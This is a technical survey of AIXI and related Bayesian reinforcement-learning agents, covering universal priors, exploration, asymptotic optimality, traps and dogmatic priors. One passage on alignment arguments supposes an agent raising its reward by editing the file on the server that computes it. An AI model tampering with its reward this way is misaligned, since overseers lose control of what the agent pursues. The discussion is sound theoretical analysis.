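# AIXI-type agents and the alignment problem: Bayesian reinforcement learning over interaction histories

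## What a Bayesian history-based agent is

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that starts out ignorant of its world, learns about it by acting in it, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning from trial, error and numerical feedback. It is the best-known of a family of agents that are both Bayesian and history-based. A Bayesian agent holds many hypotheses about the world, gives each a weight, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. A history-based agent can take into account anything it has done or perceived when making its next decision.

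No computer can run AIXI. It still interests researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because Hutter defined every part of it exactly: how the agent learns, what it assumes before learning anything, what it maximizes, and where it ends and the world begins. When such an agent misbehaves in a theoretical analysis, researchers can usually identify the part responsible.

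The design combines two older theories. Decision theory prescribes how an agent should act when it already knows the probabilities of all outcomes. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, prescribes how to predict a sequence of data from an unknown source. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) uses Solomonoff's predictor in place of the true probabilities that decision theory requires. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a gentler exposition, and Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a 500-page textbook on the subject.

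### Actions, percepts and histories

The agent and its world take turns. At time step $t$, the agent emits an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the record of all turns so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) illustrates this with a robot. Its actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

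Two functions describe the exchange. A policy maps each history to the next action, or to probabilities for it. An environment maps each history, together with the next action, to probabilities for the next percept. In this sense, an environment is one complete hypothesis about how the world would respond to every possible course of action. One environment, which the literature writes $\mu$, is the true one, and the agent does not know which. A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ together determine the probability of any history. It is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each percept, given everything earlier in the history.

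So far, the agent and the environment are nearly symmetric. Hutter pictures them as two computers that write to each other on a pair of tapes, each with a private working memory that the other cannot access. The reward breaks this symmetry. Hutter made it part of the agent's input because he expected the agent to eventually communicate with people as its environment, and he wanted people, rather than the agent, to dictate what is good. The reward therefore reaches the agent through the same channel as everything else it perceives, which will be important later.

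Most work in reinforcement learning uses a simpler description, the Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The latest observation, called the state, therefore contains everything relevant, and the agent needs no memory. Leike notes that most Atari video games fit this description if the last four frames count as one observation. Daily life does not fit it, because people often have to remember what they cannot currently see, such as which groceries are missing at home when they are in a supermarket. Adding a hidden state behind the percepts gives a partially observable Markov decision process, which can describe every environment if the hidden state may be the history itself.

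History-based agents also don't require ergodicity, roughly the assumption that the agent can always get back to where it was. Losing an Atari game returns the player to the start, but a robot that has driven off a cliff can't try again. Leike's general setting allows for such irreversible mistakes.

This generality makes learning harder. Standard algorithms for Markov decision processes learn about a state by visiting it many times, but a history never recurs, since every step makes it longer. The agent can use experience of one history to choose actions after another only through hypotheses that cover both, so it needs a set of hypotheses from the start and a way to rank them.

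### Discounting and value

The agent aims to maximize total reward, which may be infinite over an endless future. The usual remedy is a discount function, which gives the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k \geq 0$ such that the weights have a finite sum. Geometric discounting, the most common choice, sets $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for some constant $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, only one per cent of the remaining weight lies more than 459 steps ahead, so an agent that plans that far loses almost nothing by ignoring later rewards. Theorists call this distance the effective horizon. A fixed lifetime of $m$ steps is a special case in which the weights are equal up to step $m$ and zero afterwards.

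Leike assigns each weight to a specific time step, regardless of how far that step is from the present. The relative weight the agent gives to the rewards at steps 500 and 501 therefore stays the same as time passes.

The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h_{<t}$ (everything before step $t$), is the expected discounted reward from then on:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

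Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all continuations of the history, weighted by their probability under $\pi$ and $\nu$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the remaining weight, keeps the value between 0 and 1 whenever the rewards lie in that range. An optimal policy for $\nu$ attains the highest possible value after every history. At least one such policy exists if rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and percepts.

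### The mixture and how evidence changes it

An agent that knew $\mu$ would face only a planning problem, perhaps a laborious one, but with a definite answer. The Bayesian agent does not know $\mu$. It works with a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments and gives each candidate $\nu$ a positive starting weight $w(\nu)$, its prior. To predict the next percept it averages the predictions of all candidates by their current weights:

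$$\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\;\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

This average, $\xi$, is the Bayesian mixture. Once the percept has arrived, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t}a_te_t)=w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\;\frac{\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

A candidate gains weight if it gave the actual percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that accompanies a software implementation of these agents, compares this procedure to Karl Popper's picture of science as conjecture and refutation. A candidate is refuted only if it gave the actual percept probability zero, in which case its weight drops to zero permanently. The agent's own actions are inputs to the candidates rather than evidence about them, so only percepts change the weights.

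Aslanides also notes that $\xi$ has the same form as any environment, taking a history and an action and returning probabilities for the next percept. The agent can therefore treat the mixture as if it were the real world and follow the policy that is optimal in it. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) call this agent AI$\xi$ in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Its one strong assumption is that the class contains $\mu$. If it does, the agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth, but the same isn't guaranteed for its estimates of other policies.

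As an example, an agent can pull one of two levers, and each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent observes nothing else, and earlier pulls don't affect later rewards. The agent considers two environments. In environment A, the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the right lever with probability 0.5. In environment B, these probabilities are swapped. The agent starts with weight 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B.

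Under the mixture, the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the right lever with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, so the agent pulls left. Suppose it gets 0. That result had probability 0.1 under A, 0.5 under B, and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 under the mixture. The new weight of A is 0.08/0.18, or 4/9, and the new weight of B is 0.10/0.18, or 5/9. The left lever now has an expected reward of 0.678 and the right 0.722, so an agent that looks one step ahead switches levers. One failed pull changed the odds from 4 to 1 in favor of A to 5 to 4 in favor of B, because failure on the left was five times as likely under B as under A.

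The levers have no memory, but the agent's choice depends on the record of past pulls. For this reason, Leike remarks that a learning agent is never Markovian, even in a world that is. Uncertainty also lowers the agent's expected reward. An agent that knew which environment was real would expect 0.9 from its first pull in either case, while the uncertain agent expects 0.82 because it has to choose one lever for both. In general, the best value attainable in the mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the best values in the separate environments.

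Now suppose the agent plans two pulls ahead instead of one, with no discounting and starting from the original weights. Pulling left twice regardless of the result is worth 1.64. Pulling left and then switching if the first pull fails is worth 1.648. The difference is small (an 18 per cent chance of gaining 0.044), but it arises because the agent will know more after the first pull and can count on using that knowledge, which a one-step planner leaves out entirely.

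In this example, planning further ahead changes only the second pull, but with other payoffs it can change the first as well. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 in both environments, while the right lever always gives 1 in one environment and never in the other, and the agent gives the two environments equal weight. A one-step planner pulls the left lever, since its expected reward is 0.6 against 0.5 for the right. Over two pulls, choosing left both times has an expected reward of 1.2. Pulling the right lever first gives 0.5 on average and reveals which environment is real, so the agent can then stay with the right lever if it gives rewards or switch to the left if it doesn't, for an expected total of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3. The two-step planner therefore gives up 0.1 in expected reward on the first pull to gain 0.2 on the second. It has no separate drive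 to explore, and it experiments only because that is part of the plan with the highest expected reward. Leike insists, against a common simplification, that Bayesian agents do explore when the expected gain makes up for the immediate reward they give up.

### The universal prior and the AIXI rule

Someone had to supply the two environments and their weights by hand. Hutter wanted an agent that could cope with any world, so he used the largest class of environments he could work with, the computable ones, whose probabilities some computer program can calculate. (The formal class is slightly larger for technical reasons.) Leike considers computability a mild restriction, since quantum mechanics and general relativity are both computable theories and nothing suggests that the physical universe isn't computable.

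This class is infinite, so its members cannot all have equal weight. The universal prior gives an environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Here $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on some fixed universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Hutter traces the idea to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that is consistent with the data, so every computable environment gets some weight. Ockham advised preferring the simpler explanation, so environments with shorter programs get more. The ranking depends on the choice of universal machine, which turns out to matter a great deal.

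Equivalently, suppose a program is written by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so that a particular program $p$ of length $|p|$ comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$. The universal prior's probability for a sequence of percepts is the chance that this random program outputs those percepts when fed the agent's actions.

AIXI is the agent that maximizes expected total reward under the mixture built from this prior. With a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, the rule for choosing the action at step $t$ fits on one line:

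$$a_t^{\text{AIXI}}=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-|p|}.$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum is the agent's model of the world. $U$ is the universal machine, and $p$ ranges over all programs that output the percepts $e_1,\ldots,e_m$ when fed the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_m$. These percepts include the ones the agent has already received, so a program that fails to reproduce the past contributes nothing. Bayes' rule is hidden in that condition. The usual division by the total probability of the past is missing because it would be the same for every action and could not change their order.
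- The bracket adds up the rewards in one imagined future.
- Each sum over a percept averages over the world's possible answers at that step.
- Each "max" picks the best action at a later step. It comes after the sums over earlier percepts, so the later action may differ according to what the agent has seen by then, just as the second pull of the lever depended on the result of the first.
- The "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan. The agent performs it, receives a real percept, and does the whole calculation again with a history one step longer.

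To bring discounting back, one multiplies each reward by its discount weight and lets $m$ grow without limit. Some programs stop producing output partway, which makes the universal mixture a semimeasure, a probability assignment whose total may fall below one. Leike found that the one-line version handles these programs incorrectly. It counts only programs that keep going until step $m$, so it omits rewards that a program would have delivered before stopping. Leike's version works step by step and multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching it. He calls the change a minor technical correction, and it leaves the rest of the construction intact.

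Hutter's choice for each part can be replaced with another. Replacing the reward in the bracket with some other function of the history gives a different agent that learns the same way. Aslanides and colleagues describe several such agents that maximize knowledge gained instead of reward, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) works out the mathematics for utility functions in general. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) keeps the Bayesian updating but applies it to predictors of future reward, without modeling the environment.

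### An agent no computer can run

Evaluating the last sum in the formula requires knowing which of infinitely many programs produce a given string of percepts. Some programs run forever without printing the next symbol, and no general procedure can distinguish them from programs that are only slow. Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable for the same reason.

Leike measured how incomputable AIXI is. Some incomputable quantities are limit computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though it never indicates that it has settled. AIXI is not even limit computable. An agent can be limit computable if its value may fall short of the optimum by less than some margin $\varepsilon$, however small, because the algorithm no longer has to determine whether two actions are exactly tied.

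Hutter's answer was a bounded variant, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and lets each run for time $t$. He argued that it outperforms every other agent under the same limits. But its computing time grows as $t\cdot 2^l$, so a length limit of 100 bits multiplies $t$ by about $10^{30}$. Leike adds that AIXI*tl* depends on an automated theorem prover to certify which policies are good, and that it does not converge to AIXI as the limits increase.

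One reason to study such an agent is that some problems remain hard even with unlimited computing power. Perfect chess becomes trivial, since a machine can search every line of play. Hutter observes that driving a car or surviving in the wild stays hard because nobody has said precisely what the problem is, and he offers AIXI as a way to state it. Leike sets computation aside for a related reason. An agent with infinite resources must still learn what world it is in and decide how much to risk in finding out, and its failures can't be due to a lack of speed. He treats AIXI as a descriptive model, an abstraction from whatever a strong AI will eventually be, and warns against reading it as a blueprint. Neural networks easily outperform approximations of AIXI, and a separate argument is needed to show how much of the abstraction applies to systems built from them.

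*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI as the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the upper bound of intelligence, defined as expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. No agent can do better by that measure, but the measure weights environments the same way AIXI's prior does, so the result comes close to restating AIXI's definition. Leike showed how much depends on the choice of prior and concluded that AIXI gives only a relative theory of intelligence.

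## What the agent learns and why it may stop exploring

A Bayesian agent eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour correctly, provided that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Leike proves this for any policy $\pi$ and any environment $\mu$ in the agent's class. Along the history that $\pi$ and $\mu$ actually produce,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0\quad\text{with probability 1},$$

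so the mixture's estimate of the policy's value approaches its real value. Theorists call this on-policy convergence, because it holds only for the policy that generates the history.

The proof uses the fact that $\xi$ is a weighted sum with $\mu$ among its terms, so it gives every sequence of percepts at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. The agent therefore never rules out anything that has a real chance of happening. A theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962 then implies that, as the history grows, the mixture's probabilities for the whole remaining future approach the true ones. The agent's value estimates also approach the true values, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a small error in the probabilities can cause only a small error in the expected reward. Learning can also be quick. When Solomonoff's predictor faces a deterministic, computable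 sequence of bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence bounds the number of wrong predictions.

None of this applies to actions the agent doesn't take. In the second lever example above, the left lever gave a reward with probability 0.6 in both environments, while the right lever always gave one in the first environment and never in the second. An agent that only pulls the left lever gets no evidence about the right one. After a million pulls, it knows the left lever's reward rate almost exactly, but it still considers it equally likely that the right lever always gives a reward or never does.

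### Why a rational agent stops exploring

An agent can thus judge its own policy accurately while a much better one is available. To exclude this, *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, introduced two standards. Both compare the agent's value with $V^*_\mu$, the best value attainable from its current position. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

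$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0\quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. An agent can meet the weak standard while making infinitely many mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With geometric discounting, the gap is at least $1-\gamma$ at each of those steps, so the agent fails the strong standard, but the average gap goes to zero.

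Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in the class of all computable environments, but it meets neither standard, because exploring eventually stops being worth the reward the agent expects to lose by it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the risky action never gives any reward. It spreads the rest over the possible starting steps, with 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, and progressively less for later steps. The discount factor is 0.9.

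Always choosing the safe action has a value of 0.5. Trying the risky action at step 0, and returning to the safe one if it fails, has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the agent explores. If the agent instead tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, this rules out every starting step up to 100 and leaves a probability of only 1/103 that the action will ever give reward. Even if any such reward would start immediately, another attempt has a value of at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455. This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the risky action starts giving reward at step 200, the agent collects half the available reward from then on, while all its predictions about the safe action come true.

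Orseau (2013) proved in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* that every Bayes-optimal agent whose class includes all computable environments has this problem, whatever its prior. In Leike's version of the proof, the true environment $\mu$ has a safe action that gives reward 1/2 and an exploratory action that leads into a corridor without rewards and eventually back out. The corridor gets longer over time, so that an agent entering at step $t$ gives up all but a fraction $1/t$ of its discounted future reward.

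Suppose the agent entered the corridor infinitely often. At each entrance its real value would be at most $1/t$, which shrinks to zero, and by on-policy convergence its own estimate would shrink to zero too. But $\mu$ is deterministic and predicts every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below the initial $w(\mu)$. The safe action is worth 1/2 in $\mu$, so the agent's estimate of its best option is always at least $w(\mu)/2$ and cannot shrink to zero. The agent therefore enters the corridor only finitely many times.

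Now take a second environment that is identical to $\mu$ until the agent has given up exploring, after which the abandoned action leads to rewards of 1. The agent sees the same percepts and acts the same way in both environments. From then on, it earns 1/2 at each step when it could earn 1, so the average gap doesn't vanish either. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

*From AGI to ASI* credits AIXI with implicitly solving the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. This is right by AIXI's own measure, since no policy has a higher expected reward averaged over AIXI's prior. But a policy with the best average can still do badly in some environments, and the real one may be among them. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) attributes this to discounting, which forces the agent to start exploiting before it has explored enough to overcome the biases of its prior.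 With a sufficiently dogmatic prior, the agent may not explore at all. According to *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), Bayesian agents can fall short even when the class contains only finitely many deterministic environments, all with positive weight.

The agent's inference works well throughout, but its choice of what data to collect causes problems. Hutter proved that when another policy produces the history, AIXI learns to act optimally from it if any agent could. He also showed that a Bayesian agent explores enough by itself if its hypotheses are all finite Markov decision processes in which every state stays within reach, and its effective horizon keeps growing. Geometric discounting keeps the horizon fixed, so the guarantee fails even for these processes.

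### Adding exploration

An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring forever, because the environment may change after it stops. Each exploration has to last a whole effective horizon, because the reward may lie at the end of a path that long. Taking random actions with a decaying probability isn't enough. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ may miss something that becomes visible only once every $2^t$ steps.

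Knowledge-seeking agents explore deliberately. They ignore reward and choose the policy from which they expect to learn the most. Leike describes two versions. The first maximizes the entropy of future percepts, roughly how unpredictable they are. In the lever example, looking one step ahead, it pulls the right lever first, which is worth 1 bit. The right lever then holds no more surprises, while each pull of the left one is still worth 0.97 bits, so the agent pulls left forever. It would do so even if a third lever still had something to teach it, as long as that lever's results were less random. The second version maximizes information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about which environment is real. Over an exploration that lasts until step $m$, the gain is

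$$\mathrm{IG}=\mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot\mid h_{<t})\big)-\mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot\mid h_{1:m})\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}$ is the entropy of the weights. The left lever never changes the weights, so it now counts for nothing. An agent of this kind learns the value of all policies, including those it doesn't follow. (How it fares when it can choose its own observations is a separate matter, which comes up with the delusion box.)

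Lattimore's BayesExp combines this agent with AIXI. It uses a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that slowly falls to zero. At each decision, it calculates how much it could expect to learn over one effective horizon. If this amount exceeds the threshold, it follows the information-seeking policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step of the reward-maximizing policy and checks again. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so these periods of exploration become rarer and their effect on average performance fades. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

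Thompson sampling explores without measuring information. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were real, and then draws again. If it draws an overly optimistic environment, the predicted rewards don't arrive and that environment loses weight. If it draws an overly pessimistic one, it may learn nothing, because the resulting cautious policy may do exactly as well as predicted. But the true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent also keeps drawing it or something close to it, and the rewards it then collects lower the weights of the pessimistic environments.

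Leike proved that the expected gap between Thompson sampling and the optimal policy goes to zero. He left open whether Thompson sampling meets the weak standard, though Cohen and colleagues list it among the agents that do. It fails the strong standard because the agent sometimes commits to a long excursion that it should abandon after one step.

Agents with these guarantees give up reward in the meantime. Leike considers a row of levers in which the first gives a reward slightly below 1, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. If there are 100 other levers and the first gives 0.99, an agent with a short enough horizon should stay with the first, and it loses 1 unit of reward in 100 pulls. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one and loses about 50 units.

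The strong standard is harder to meet, and Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets it in all computable environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a randomized agent, Inq, that meets it. Inq is more likely to begin an exploratory expedition when it expects to learn more from it. The proof for Inq requires a bounded effective horizon, and the paper leaves open whether an agent without that bound could also meet the standard.

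### What exploration costs in a world with traps

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding exploration, particularly Thompson sampling, to alleviate AIXI's failure. This is sound advice where mistakes are reversible. Leike calls an environment recoverable if the loss from acting badly until step $t$ and optimally afterwards shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. In such environments, with a well-behaved discount function, Thompson sampling's average loss per step, compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start, goes to zero.

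Without recoverability, no agent has such a guarantee. Suppose one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Whichever action the agent picks is wrong in some environment, and later learning can't undo the mistake.

Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid such a trap, because both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. Once an agent is in a trap where no action yields any reward, all its actions are optimal. Worse, Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent with the strong guarantee keeps trying everything it can, including whatever might destroy it.

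The theorem concerns any event $E$, such as the destruction of the agent. $E$ is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which following a particular computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause $E$ with probability at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 either $E$ happens or $E$ stops being accessible.

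The proof starts from an agent that has tried some course of action $n$ times in a recurring situation and then never tries it again. The agent's evidence is consistent with a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent tries once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to approach the best possible value in that environment too, which requires another attempt. The same reasoning applies after every further attempt, so the agent tries the course of action infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand of them is about 1 in 23,000.

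The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents because it requires the dangerous situation to recur at a steady frequency. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything in this sense, even if they could reach a heaven.

Under the theorem, the agent can escape destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world can lose every means of destroying itself only by losing much of its ability to act, though they concede that an event could also become inaccessible for more esoteric reasons.

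The demand for success in every computable environment is easier to question. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, and he realized then, before he knew the term, that he could not be asymptotically optimal. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that excludes such hypotheses in advance, but then someone has to know which untested possibilities it can safely ignore. AIXI's decision to stop exploring therefore looks less like a defect, and the authors call it reasonable. They propose that the agent leave exploration to a human mentor.

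### From AIXI to agents that run

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the best-known attempt to run something like AIXI on a computer. It is now mainly of historical interest. It replaces AIXI's class of all programs with context trees, which predict the next symbol from a limited number of recent ones. It also approximates the full calculation over all futures with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some futures and concentrates on the promising ones. Veness and colleagues tested it on small problems such as tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of the maze. The theorems above don't carry over to it in general, because a context tree with a short memory can't represent most environments.

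In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed a different design, Self-AIXI, which does not plan. It learns a model of its own policy alongside a model of the environment, simulates the two together to estimate the reward each action would lead to, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its original optimality proof relied on assumptions that *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes as unjustified. To fix this, the paper has Self-AIXI take a random action with a small constant probability. The agent then comes within a margin of the optimum that depends on how often it acts at random.

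The paper's own agent, AIQI, also drops the model of the environment. Each of its hypotheses takes a history and an action and gives probabilities for the total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps. Because the agent learns the true total only $H$ steps later, AIQI sorts its time steps into $N$ interleaved series, with $N$ at least $H$, and keeps a separate Bayesian mixture for each. Every earlier total in a series is then complete by the time the next prediction is due. AIQI acts at random with probability $\tau$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted total.

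For any margin $\varepsilon$, suitable settings guarantee that AIQI's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, the theorem allows at most one random action per thousand steps and requires $H$ to be at least 66 and $N$ to exceed $H$ by at least 38. The guarantee depends largely on the constant rate of exploration, which gives every finite sequence of actions a chance that never shrinks. This constant exploration also makes the agent vulnerable to traps. If AIQI always had two actions, one of which pressed a fatal button, and took one random action per thousand steps, it would press the button after 2,000 steps on average, even if it never expected to gain anything by it.

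The proof requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true probabilities of its future rewards. This is demanding because those probabilities depend on AIQI's later behaviour, which depends in turn on its hypotheses. The known way to meet this condition uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to benefit from someone else's exploration. From a history that another policy produced, it learns how well actions turned out under that policy, which may differ from how well they would turn out if AIQI acted optimally afterwards.

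### How much competence an argument may assume

On-policy convergence shows that an agent will learn to predict the results of what it already does, but not that it will discover new actions. Many arguments about alignment begin by claiming such a discovery, for example that a sufficiently capable agent will find out how to raise its reward by editing a file on the server that computes it. If the agent edits the file regularly, it will come to predict the resulting rewards accurately. Whether it ever tries depends on how likely a payoff is under its hypotheses, how much reward it would lose by trying, and what it has learned from other files and servers.

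The agent may learn a lot from that experience about actions it hasn't tried. A short program that explains how files behave in general also predicts what happens to a file the agent has never touched, so a Bayesian agent may correctly predict an action's effects the first time it takes that action. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will have such knowledge, but a safety case can't rely on the agent lacking it.

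If we assume the agent uses one of the exploration schemes above, we can conclude that it will make the discovery. But an agent that is certain to find every recurring opportunity is also certain to try every recurring danger, so we can't then assume that it will survive for long in a hazardous world.

These theorems describe only limits as time goes to infinity. Leike notes that any finite number of steps makes no difference to them, so an asymptotically optimal agent can be arbitrarily lazy at first. Without further assumptions, no rate of convergence holds across all computable environments. An agent's knowledge after a year of operation therefore depends on what it has seen by then and on its prior.

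## How the choice of prior shapes behaviour

The weights in the universal prior depend on the reference machine, which is the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Hutter's definition allows any universal Turing machine. If an environment's shortest program is 50 bits long on one reference machine and 80 bits long on another, its starting weight is about a billion times smaller on the second.

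The disagreement has a limit. A universal machine can run programs for any other universal machine if they come with a compiler, a fixed piece of code that translates them. The shortest programs for an environment $\nu$ on two machines $U$ and $U'$ therefore differ in length by at most a constant, which depends on the compilers and is the same for every environment:

$$|K_U(\nu)-K_{U'}(\nu)|\le c_{U,U'}.$$

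According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists usually call the choice of universal machine largely insignificant because of the invariance theorem, and they prove only theorems that hold for all such machines. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) gives a related defence, that different universal priors converge as data accumulate.

This defence is reasonable for prediction, because changing the machine raises the earlier bound on the errors of Solomonoff's predictor by at most a multiple of $c_{U,U'}$, however long the sequence is. The constant can still be large in practice. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on data from one machine's prior and tested on data from another's. The average-case guarantee keeps the same form, but the weight of an environment can change by a factor of up to $4^{c_{U,U'}}$, which is about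 $10^{60}$ for a constant of 100 bits.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter show that AIXI cannot have an invariance theorem to limit the effect of the choice of prior. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guesses, but an agent's actions affect what it observes, and therefore which of its beliefs the evidence can correct.

Their simpler example applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and two actions, 0 and 1. They design a machine that reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key and flips the agent's action at each step where the key has a 1. All keys are equally likely, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The machine is artificial, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and the designer has to rebuild it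 for a longer lifetime.

### The dogmatic prior

The second example is more troubling, because it makes AIXI follow almost any policy the designer of the prior chooses. Given a computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing", and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, the designer defines an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent's actions match $\pi$. After the first action that departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.

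Since $\pi$ is computable, $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's class of environments, and a universal prior may give it a large weight. For some small $\varepsilon>0$, the new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This prior still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it counts as universal. The odds between its two parts are 1 to $\varepsilon$ in favour of $\nu$, or 100 to 1 when $\varepsilon=0.01$.

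As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both parts give each percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 100 to 1 even after a million steps. If the agent departs from $\pi$, it expects hell with probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. In the remaining cases it can hope for at most the maximum value of 1. Departing is therefore worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$, while following $\pi$ is worth as much as it was under $\xi$. The theorem follows: after any history consistent with $\pi$ in which

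$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)>\varepsilon,$$

the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one.

The same construction works on the earlier second lever example. There, the two-step planner tried the unknown right lever first because this had an expected total of 1.3, against 1.2 for pulling left twice. Suppose its prior now includes the dogma "always pull left", with $\varepsilon=0.01$. Pulling right first is then worth 1.3/101, or about 0.013, while pulling left twice is still worth 1.2, so the agent pulls left and never finds out that the right lever was harmless.

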